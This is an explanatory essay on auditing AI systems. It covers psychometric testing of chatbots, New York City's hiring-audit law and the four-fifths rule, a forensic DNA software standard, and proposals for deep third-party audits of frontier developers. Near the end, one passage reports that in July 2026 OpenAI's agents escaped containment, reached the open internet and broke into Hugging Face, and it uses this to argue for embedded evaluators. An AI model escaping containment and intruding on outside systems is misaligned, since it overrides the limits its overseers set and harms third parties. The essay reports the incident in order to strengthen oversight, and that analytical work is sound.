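| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | How strongly the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, τ | The groups' average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors, ε | Observed scores, with equal precision in both groups |

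Suppose that among people the item "I am talkative" has an intercept of 3.0 on a five-point scale and a loading of 0.8. Among chatbots the loading is the same, but the intercept is 3.8 because developers trained them to give agreeable answers. A chatbot with average extraversion would then give the same answer, 3.8, as a person one unit above average. If instead the intercepts were equal but the chatbots' loading was only 0.2, two people two units apart in extraversion would differ by 1.6 points on the item, while two chatbots equally far apart would differ by 0.4. Someone comparing the raw scores would wrongly conclude that chatbots are nearly all alike.

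If chatbots scored 0.8 points higher than people on every item, an auditor might not be able to tell whether they were more extraverted or all their intercepts were higher. Test developers guard against this by including reverse-keyed items such as "I am quiet", where agreement counts towards a lower score. An extraverted person will agree that she is talkative and disagree that she is quiet, whereas someone who agrees with everything will agree with both statements.

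### Personality questionnaires

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) based the first of two experiments in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* on reverse-keyed items. They rescored a 50-item questionnaire so that a high number always meant more of the trait, then subtracted the average for reverse-keyed items from the average for ordinary ones. The result should be near zero for someone who answers consistently and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. Among 1,015,342 people who had taken the questionnaire online, the average was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 both scored about 1.5, which fewer than one person in 200 would match. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people but within the normal human range.

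In the second experiment, each of the three chatbots completed the Big Five Inventory-2 a hundred times, with a different persona each time, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga. People's answers to this questionnaire sort into five clear groups, one for each trait, but none of the chatbots' answers did, with or without personas. The researchers also calculated how well a five-factor model fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. The highest scores were 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. People's answers to a related questionnaire scored only 0.71, so the simple five-factor model describes them poorly too. A more detailed model, which allows for subscales and for a general tendency to agree, fits people's answers acceptably or nearly so, but it could not be fitted to any of the chatbots' answers because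 the estimation never settled on a solution.

The test therefore failed at the configural step, so Sühr and colleagues had no reason to compare loadings and intercepts. Yet Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, was as high as 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people. Answers to different items can correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait, so an auditor who had checked only alpha would have wrongly concluded that the test suited Llama 2 better than it suited people.

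These models are now old, and later ones may answer differently. The more recent position paper still uses GPT-4 for its worked example, this time without personas. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded on open-mindedness at 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and at 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Because the answers are standardised, squaring the loading gives the share of their variance that the trait explains, which is 36 per cent for people and about 6 per cent for GPT-4. In GPT-4 the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism, at 0.24.

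This example is weaker than it looks because the human loading describes differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 loading describes differences between runs of a single model. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality, its runs would differ only by chance and the loadings would mean nothing. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They treated one model as a population because nobody has worked out what a representative sample of models would be, and they acknowledge that this choice is open to dispute. Their result shows that researchers cannot treat repeated runs as if they were people and apply the human scoring, but it does not show that GPT-4 has no stable traits.

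Their criticism of studies that compare averages is more convincing. Such a study might report that a chatbot's personality scores do not differ significantly from the human average and conclude that its personality is human-like. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A program that answered "agree a little" to everything would score 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, so it would average 3 on any trait with equal numbers of each. A study that cannot distinguish a chatbot from this program is not evidence that the chatbot has a personality.

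### Scores on sexism, racism and morality tests

An auditor might not care about factor structure if the scores predicted what a chatbot does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined whether scores predicted behavior in 17 models, treating each model as one individual. They used a 22-item test of sexism, an eight-item test of racism against Black Americans, and a 30-item questionnaire on five moral values, such as fairness and respect for authority.

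The researchers first tested reliability by rewording the items, and most models changed their answers no more often than 144 Americans who took both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, then gave the same answer on only 19 per cent of the sexism items. Google's Gemma 3 1B changed every answer on the racism test when the researchers reversed the options, and none when they replaced the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark. A model that picked the same position on the list regardless of the wording would produce this pattern.

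Scores on the different tests were correlated as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Those that put more weight on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Jung and colleagues count this as convergent validity. But with only 17 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for even the largest of these correlations runs from about zero to nearly 0.8.

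The researchers then gave the models realistic tasks. To measure sexism, they had the models write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, and counted words that people stereotypically use about each sex. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in whether they described themselves as white or Black. To measure morality, they had the models advise people on dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues about an event that the boss wanted to keep quiet. If the tests were valid for this purpose, models with higher scores should have shown more of the corresponding behaviour. For morality, the correlations were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism, they were negative, so models that seemed less prejudiced on the tests tended to show more prejudice in the tasks.

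Housing is the clearer case. The researchers rated neighbourhoods on seven indicators, including income, rent and unemployment, and measured the gap between the ratings of those the models recommended to white users and to Black users. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap widened steadily with size, from 0.86 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 in the larger ones. Larger models in a family also tended to get lower racism scores. A letting agency that chose the model with the lowest racism score could therefore easily end up with the one that steers Black tenants most strongly towards poorer areas.

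Differences in capability may partly explain the negative correlation. A model can steer users by race only if it has learned which neighbourhoods are rich and which are poor, and Gemma 3 1B, whose gap was only 0.01, may have learned too little about them. Larger models may have learned more about both cities and which statements to reject. This explanation would not make the test any more useful to an auditor.

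The evidence on sexism is less secure. The models' scores for the letters fell between 1.42 and 1.75, and a single model's score often varied by about 0.1 from run to run, so the ranking is uncertain. The scoring is also flawed, because the published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her research" therefore scores a communal word where an otherwise identical letter that praises "his research" does not. The researchers averaged this category with four others, which reduces the error but does not remove it. Because realistic tasks can have flaws like this, they need validating as much as questionnaires do.

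Jung and colleagues suggest that items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. In the factor model, safety training would lower the intercepts of offensive items without affecting whatever makes the letters biased. People also hide prejudice on questionnaires, but their scores are still somewhat related to their behavior.

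Exams designed for people raise a similar problem. The bar exam does not test whether lawyers will invent precedents, but those who pass can usually be trusted not to, because in people the relevant knowledge and habits tend to go together. Sühr and colleagues discuss the publicity about language models passing the bar exam alongside a case in which an American judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing decisions that an AI system had made up. No evidence suggests that the lawyers relied on the exam results, so the case illustrates the risk but does not prove that exam scores cause misplaced trust.

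### Evidence in favour of human tests

Other researchers have found that some models' answers to human questionnaires are far from random. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two personality questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes, such as aggression and creativity. They simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the items and five ways of presenting the answer options.

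The results depended heavily on training. The two questionnaires' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.00 in Llama 2 70B without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The average was about 0.8 in the chat version of the same model and 0.90 in GPT-4o. The researchers also required each scale's correlation with its counterpart to exceed its correlations with scales for other traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o met this requirement with a difference of 0.48, but GPT-3.5 did not, with a difference of 0.28. In the best models, the scores also related to aggression, creativity and other attributes much as they do in people.

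These findings answer the objection that a chatbot's responses are too erratic to measure anything. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot itself has a personality, because each biography appeared in the prompts for all the tests. If a model plays a character consistently, two questionnaires about that character will agree. Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic" and suggest that the abilities that help models follow instructions also help them imitate personality. This would explain why instruction tuning made such a large difference. The researchers describe their analysis of factor structure as exploratory, and correlations within a model cannot establish that its scores are on the same scale as people's.

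The same researchers also showed that they could adjust the traits. They told models to be, for instance, "a bit" or "extremely" talkative, using nine levels. For 11 of 12 models, the questionnaire scores followed the requested levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The instructions also changed the social media posts that models wrote. So a questionnaire can be a reasonable check on whether a developer who asks for a cheerful, outgoing assistant has got one. But an auditor usually wants to know how a system behaves when nobody has told it which trait to display. The relationship between scores and posts is weaker evidence of that, because the same instruction shaped both.

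Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reach a more favourable conclusion about a different questionnaire. Its 13 items cover how useful and easy to use people find Amazon's product recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying from Amazon. They ran the questionnaire 500 times on each of four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3) and compared the results with answers from 248 people. The loadings were similar, ranging from 0.86 to 0.94 for GPT-4o and from 0.78 to 0.93 for people. Only LLaMA-2 failed the check for convergent validity.

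However, the relationships between the constructs differed. Among people, ease of use was much more strongly associated with the intention to buy (a coefficient of 0.65) than usefulness was (0.22). For GPT-4o, usefulness had the stronger association (0.46, compared with 0.30 for ease of use). Li and colleagues count this as agreement because all the coefficients are positive and statistically significant. But a retailer that used GPT-4o in place of customers would improve usefulness before ease of use, which is the wrong order for its customers. The study reports no test of invariance, so similar loadings do not justify comparing average scores either.

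The high loadings could also partly reflect how the researchers produced variation in the answers. Since the models gave nearly the same answers every time, the researchers picked a random first question, assigned it a random answer, and let the model answer the rest with all its previous answers in view. A model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers will give correlated answers whatever the questions are about. It is also unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to agree that it will "definitely purchase products again from Amazon".

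### Building tests for AI systems

Critics who recommend psychometric methods have to say what a test designed for AI would measure. Wang and colleagues propose identifying the constructs that explain how systems perform, writing items to measure them, and then checking the test for reliability and validity. For a general medical assistant, the constructs might be clinical reasoning and communication skills. They hope that a few well-chosen constructs would predict performance on tasks nobody has thought to test, which a list of past tasks cannot do.

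Some human constructs would need redefining for AI. Emotional intelligence in people includes awareness of one's own emotions, but Wang and colleagues would drop that part for AI and keep the ability to recognise and respond to a user's emotions. Some indicators would have to be dropped entirely. Quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, whereas smaller language models are usually both faster and less capable. Other constructs might matter far more for AI than for people. Confabulation, which means producing false memories without intending to deceive, is mostly a symptom of neurological illness in humans, but language models routinely do something similar.

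To score such tests, Wang and colleagues suggest item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. Its most common form gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability is one half. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability rises as ability passes the item's difficulty, and it plays much the same role as the loading in a factor model. For an item with a = 1.5 and a test-taker whose ability is one unit above its difficulty, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82.

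A plain percentage score ignores these differences between items. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Sühr and colleagues point out. Suppose one model gets 90 per cent of the law questions and 50 per cent of the chemistry questions right, while another gets 70 and 90 per cent. Pooling the questions puts the first model ahead by 84 per cent to 73, but weighting the subjects equally puts the second ahead by 80 to 70. If a developer trained a model further on legal texts, its pooled score would rise, but it would be odd to call that an increase in general intelligence. Item response theory requires the tester to specify what ability the items are supposed to share and then check whether they do, though the tester must still decide which subjects matter.

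The theory also shows when a test has become too easy. An item's information, a² × P × (1 − P), determines how precisely it can measure a test-taker's ability. With a = 1.5, the information is about 0.56 when the item's difficulty matches the test-taker's ability and about 0.024 when the item is three units too easy. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a hundred well-matched items give a standard error of 0.13 and a hundred of the easy ones give 0.64. If two models both score 99 per cent on a benchmark, the auditor learns very little about which is better, however many questions the benchmark has.

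Psychologists also use the theory to find unfair items. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. Suppose the item above has a difficulty of 0 for one group and 1 for the other. At an ability of 1, test-takers in the first group would have a 0.82 chance of answering correctly, and those in the second a 0.50 chance. To detect this, a tester matches people from the two groups by their scores on the rest of the test and compares their answers to the suspect item. This checks for invariance one item at a time. Differences in b correspond roughly to differences in intercepts, and differences in a to differences in loadings.

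For AI systems, the groups could be models from different developers. If one developer's models do far better on a particular item than other models of equal ability, the item may have been in their training data. The method works only if most of the other items are fair, because the tester uses them to match models by ability. If a developer had trained its models on the whole test, every item would be easier for them, and they would merely appear more able.

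### The missing population

All these methods need a population of test-takers from which to estimate loadings, difficulties and discriminations, and nobody has satisfactorily defined that population for AI. Jung and colleagues counted each model as an individual and left out factor analysis because they did not know how to construct a proper sample. Serapio-García and colleagues created respondents with biographies, and others have used repeated runs. The choice of population determines what a result describes. Loadings from 1,250 personas describe how one model varies its performance between characters, but a buyer choosing between two models needs to know how models differ from each other.

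If an auditor counts models as individuals, which seems the natural choice, the sample is small and its members are closely related. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which found three underlying abilities: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. That is about one model per task, whereas the human sample in the personality example had nearly eight people per item. Sühr and colleagues offer another possible explanation for such patterns, which is that scores on many benchmarks may rise together simply because some models are larger and had more training data. That may or may not amount to greater intelligence.

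There are far more models on public leaderboards. One hosted by the company Hugging Face listed about 4,500, but many of them are adaptations of a small number of originals. When a sample consists of groups of related members, statisticians estimate its effective size as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of members, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. If the 4,500 models came from 30 originals, with 150 adaptations each and a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth about 37 independent models. Even those 37 would not be fully independent, because developers train on much of the same text from the internet. New models would also keep changing the population, and a difficulty estimated from last year's models might not apply to this year's.

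Experiments can make up for some of this. Researchers can alter a model's activations, training or instructions and see whether its scores change as the theory predicts. They can also give all the models the same practice on a task before testing them, which removes one unfair advantage. But the work may take a long time. Sühr and colleagues describe how psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory.

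Auditors who cannot wait that long can instead make narrower claims, such as that a particular chatbot recommended poorer neighbourhoods to Black users than to white users. That finding holds whether or not racism is a meaningful construct for language models, and it does not require deciding which other models belong in the population.

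## The case for checking systems against a fixed rule

If an auditor finds that a chatbot steers Black users towards poorer neighbourhoods, someone still has to decide what its developer must do about it. Legislators can settle this in advance by setting a requirement for every system of a given kind. A conformity audit then checks whether a system meets that requirement.

Drink-driving law checks drivers against a fixed rule. Fitness to drive is a construct, but most countries set a limit on blood alcohol rather than have courts hear experts argue about each driver's reflexes. The limit misjudges some drivers, but everyone can know it beforehand, and a second laboratory can retest the sample. Researchers have established that crash risk rises with blood alcohol, and the police can rely on that work without repeating it for each driver.

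Advocates of fixed rules want regulators of AI to have the same advantages. Validation leaves more room for argument, because people who define "safe" differently will disagree about the evidence, and a vendor facing a fine can hire its own psychologist to dispute the regulator's. Both sides can check that 36 divided by 90 is 0.40, so a calculation leaves them little to dispute. Fixed rules also cost less to apply. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* argues that a standard procedure makes systems comparable and matters most to the many organisations that cannot afford to design their own. Jin and colleagues report that Lam and colleagues, who have conducted audits under New York City's hiring law, want requirements that let auditors "form an unambiguous opinion about whether a given criterion is satisfied".

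### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City was the first place in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or filters candidates for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

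Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its accompanying rules, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

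The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 36 of 90 in another. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

Many tools give scores and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This substitute can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves with an average of 50 points, but the standard deviation is 10 in the first group and 15 in the second. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 75, it will interview 0.6 per cent of the first group and 4.8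 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.13.

The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, each has a ratio of 0.60. Together they select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1.

The law sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers need not act on an audit's results. The law specifies the calculation and requires the results to be published, but leaves readers to judge them.

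### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits usually judge the results by the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued. A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intended it to.

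The ratio in the example above is exactly at the threshold. With one fewer selection in the second group, that group's rate would be 35/90, or 0.389, and the ratio would fall to 0.78, changing the result from acceptable to suspicious.

Chance could easily account for that applicant. The standard error of the logarithm of a ratio of two selection rates is

√((1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)) = √(0.50/50 + 0.60/36) ≈ 0.163

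which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio from 0.58 to 1.10. The data fit a tool that disadvantages the second group severely and also one that slightly favours it. The Guidelines' authors knew about this problem. They called the rule a rule of thumb and allowed agencies to act on smaller differences that were statistically significant, or to disregard larger ones that came from very few applicants. Those allowances make the rule more accurate, but they also bring back the expert judgement that a fixed rule was supposed to replace.

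### A good ratio from a useless tool

A tool that selects applicants at random has no validity, because its choices are unrelated to their ability to do the job. Yet with 10,000 applicants in each of two groups and a selection rate of 45 per cent, its expected impact ratio is about 0.99. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them would do the job well. If the tool picks 100 at random, about 20 of them will do the job well, while a better tool might find 50 who would. Both tools could have an impact ratio of 1, and an audit under Local Law 144 would not distinguish between them.

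In small samples, the random tool can fail by chance. With groups of 100 and 90, as in the earlier example, its expected ratio is about 0.88 rather than 1, because the auditor always divides by the higher rate. The ratio would fall below 0.80 about one time in six. Comparing more groups raises the chance that at least one will fall below the threshold, and the city's rules call for comparing as many as 14 combinations of sex and race.

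The Uniform Guidelines partly dealt with validity. An employer whose procedure had an adverse impact had to show that the procedure was related to the job, and much of the document explains how. New York City adopted the ratio without this requirement. But even the full Guidelines would not have required an employer to justify the random tool, since it has no adverse impact.

Supporters of the law can fairly reply that it is meant to expose discrimination. Their further argument, that an employer who buys a useless tool mostly harms itself, is weaker. Such a tool also harms qualified applicants whom it rejects at random, and its vendor can advertise that it passed an independent audit without explaining what the auditor examined. The audits are narrow even as tests of discrimination, because they cover race and sex but not age or disability. Wright and colleagues prefer to call them "disparate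 impact" audits because "bias audit" implies a broader test.

### What happened after the law took effect

Few employers published anything. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that tips from lawyers and auditors, and his publication's own searches, had turned up audit results from five companies. In a later study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, which means fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

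The rest may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can conclude that the law does not apply because its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, and it need not tell anyone. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a company that has no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

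Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really be that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have decided that their tools fell outside the law and published nothing. Employers have a legal reason not to publish poor results, and it became stronger in December 2025, when New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise discrimination claims based on effect alone. A low ratio on an employer's website could now help a rejected applicant to sue.

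*Auditing Work* (2024) helps to explain the results. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool, auditors struggled to get data from vendors and employers, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Even with a fixed formula, an auditor could have to negotiate over almost everything that went into it.

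The city did little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Nine of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place, according to Employsome, another commercial site.

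The gap between one problem and 17 counts against the claim that a fixed rule brings different auditors to the same verdict. Besides doing arithmetic, someone checking compliance had to find the posted audit and decide whether it and the notice were adequate. However, the law did give the Comptroller something definite to check, and showing that a city department had done a poor job of assessing whether hiring tools were "fair" would have been much harder.

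### Changes in 2026

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September to help build cases. In October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from blaming their technology for violations of consumer law. It also won a $131.5 million settlement from DoorDash, though under the city's laws on delivery workers, not Local Law 144. The settlement shows that the department can win large sums when it pursues a case, so its enforcement of Local Law 144 need not stay weak.

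The federal government has been withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Federal personnel officials then removed references to the Guidelines from their own hiring regulations, and the Labor Department rescinded the version for government contractors. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing most of the version for private employers, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). That version stays in force until the new rule is published and takes effect.

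New York City's auditors can go on calculating impact ratios because the formula is in the city's own rules, but they would lose the federal benchmark that gives 0.8 its meaning. Employers could still face claims based on discriminatory effect, since Congress put that liability in the statute. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever an audit reports (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Such a ban is harder to evade by publishing a number, but it leaves employers less certain whether they comply.

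### A standard for DNA software

Local Law 144 has an exact formula and a narrow aim. The standard that Jin and colleagues examined in April 2026 has a broad aim and few exact requirements. Known as ASB 018, it covers probabilistic genotyping software, which American forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA from crime scenes, often when a sample contains DNA from several people. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software returns a likelihood ratio:

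LR = P(DNA evidence | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA evidence | someone else contributed instead)

A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. A false positive is a high LR for someone who did not contribute.

ASB 018, published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, requires each laboratory to test its software for interpreting DNA samples before using it in criminal cases. The tests are meant to establish the limits of safe use, such as how many contributors a sample can have before the results become unreliable. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested.

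Jin and colleagues obtained all five reports held in the only central public repository they knew of. The reports came from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland, ran to more than 280 pages, and covered five versions of STRmix, a program that its makers say has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. The researchers listed every action that the standard says a laboratory "shall" take, interpreted ambiguous requirements as permissively as possible, and searched each report for passages that could satisfy each requirement. On that reading, all five audits complied. The researchers then compared the audits with the aims that the standard and its factsheet describe.

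The audits often left out the analyst's mistakes. In one New York City audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the report linked several false negatives to such mistakes. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst in a real case would not know. This still met the standard, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and, separately, to evaluate the analyst's inputs. A laboratory can do both without measuring how the analyst's mistakes affect accuracy.

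Laboratories chose their samples equally loosely. Relatives share more DNA than strangers, so mixtures that include them are more likely to produce false positives, but only the Colorado and Maryland laboratories set out to test such mixtures. One New York City audit tested the effect of degradation on a single sample from one person, and did not check whether degradation could lead to an innocent person being implicated. The standard requires samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework, but it does not require the laboratory to write down what that casework is, so nobody can show that the samples were unrepresentative.

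None of the reports set a clear standard of acceptable performance before testing. The Maryland laboratory found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". At the highest false positive rate, 13 of every 1,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed would wrongly suggest that they had, and a defence lawyer might well have expected fewer errors. Other reports called errors "not unexpected", or predicted that a trained analyst would notice them, without testing whether analysts did.

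As a result, the errors did not lead to any limits on the software's use. Some laboratories decided to report likelihood ratios (LRs) within a range such as 0.001 to 1,000 as inconclusive. That reduces the harm from weak false positives but does not address a false positive with an LR of a million.

A judge who hears that an audit complied with the standard may see none of this. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards, including this board's, as a reason to admit the software's results. In this setting, a compliant audit can do more harm than no audit, because without one the judge would at least know that the laboratory had shown nothing.

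The study's sample is small compared with the 91 American laboratories that use STRmix, and an accreditor might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, so they have both expertise and a professional stake. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland claims in its report to comply with it, so the standard did not cause most of these practices. But if laboratories could satisfy the standard without changing their practices, it did little to improve their work.

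### What a better rule would have to specify

Advocates of conformity audits can reply that these are faults of two particular rules. A badly drafted tax law doesn't justify letting each company decide what it owes. Jin and colleagues take a similar view and recommend more specific standards that assign each task to a named party, set the minimum work that counts as doing it, and require the preliminary steps on which later ones depend.

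Under this approach, ASB 018 would replace its instruction to "address" accuracy with a requirement that an outsider can check. The laboratory would first list the types of sample it intends to analyse and the highest error rate it will accept for each. Its own analysts, rather than the software's developer, would then run the tests and estimate the number of contributors themselves. The laboratory would publish the individual results and stop using the software on any type of sample where it failed.

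The rule would also need a minimum sample size. A laboratory needs 59 independent tests without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 5 per cent (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Maryland's main accuracy tests included only 17 five-person mixtures. Even if the software had made no errors on them, its true error rate for such mixtures could have been as high as 16 per cent at the same confidence level.

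Local Law 144 needs different repairs. To end null compliance, the city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it has no covered tool. Auditors could calculate ratios separately for each employer, at the cut-off it uses, and publish the number of applicants in each group so others can calculate the margin of error. The law could also set a consequence for a low ratio, such as a duty to justify the tool or stop using it. None of this would catch the random tool, so the city would need a separate requirement, such as evidence that the people a tool selects do better in the job than people chosen at random.

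More specific rules give an auditor less freedom to investigate something unusual, and a company can meet a numerical threshold without improving its system. In the earlier example, an employer with a ratio of 0.78 could reach 0.80 by selecting one more applicant from the second group, without changing how its tool works. Jin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the standard requires a laboratory to state a threshold but does not dictate its value. A laboratory could then declare in advance that it accepts a false negative rate of 16 per cent, but it would have to defend that figure to prosecutors and defence lawyers.

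Whoever sets the threshold still needs evidence that meeting it reduces the harm in question. Crash data provide that evidence for blood-alcohol limits. The four-fifths rule started as a convenient convention. A regulator who wanted a threshold for hiring software as defensible as blood-alcohol limits would first have to do much of the validation work that fixed rules are supposed to spare auditors.

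## The case for putting access and independence first

An auditor can apply a well-drafted rule correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the company chose the evidence. Employers in New York City had similar control, since they could decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covered them. Researchers who put access and independence first want to settle what auditors may see and who pays them before debating tests or thresholds.

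Suppose a developer uses ten models inside the company, one of which is dangerous, and lets an auditor test three of them. If the developer knows which one is dangerous and leaves it out, even a perfect test will find nothing. If the auditor picks the three at random, a perfect test has a 30 per cent chance of finding the dangerous model. A test that catches a dangerous model only 60 per cent of the time does twice as well if the auditor can run it on all ten.

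An auditor's financial interests can undermine an audit as much as missing evidence can. Suppose 20 out of 100 systems are unsafe. A strict auditor clears 76 of the 80 safe systems and 2 of the 20 unsafe ones, so about 3 per cent of the cleared systems are unsafe. An auditor who wants to be hired again clears all 80 safe systems and 15 of the unsafe ones, so about 16 per cent of the cleared systems are unsafe, which is hardly better than the 20 per cent a buyer would face with no audit. Both auditors could have run the same tests, and a buyer who sees only the clean report can't tell which auditor wrote it.

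### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues make access and independence part of their definition of an audit. A third party uses deep and secure access to non-public information to check a frontier developer's safety and security claims, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

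The paper argues for auditing the organisation as well as the model because of the risk of abstraction errors. For example, an auditor might examine the flagship product and never see a riskier model that only staff use. The company might relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so that the same model behaves differently. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests may still do harm once a developer builds it into an agent that carries out long chains of actions. Or the company may protect its public product well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

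Auditors need to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing power can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what they stood to gain from it, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

This argument became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and leaderboards. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain work from deeper audits, as would METR and Transluce, two other evaluators whose staff helped write *Frontier AI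 Auditing*. But an auditor who first sees a model after training cannot observe what it did during training.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much auditors take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still cannot detect | Cost |
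|---|---|---|---|---|
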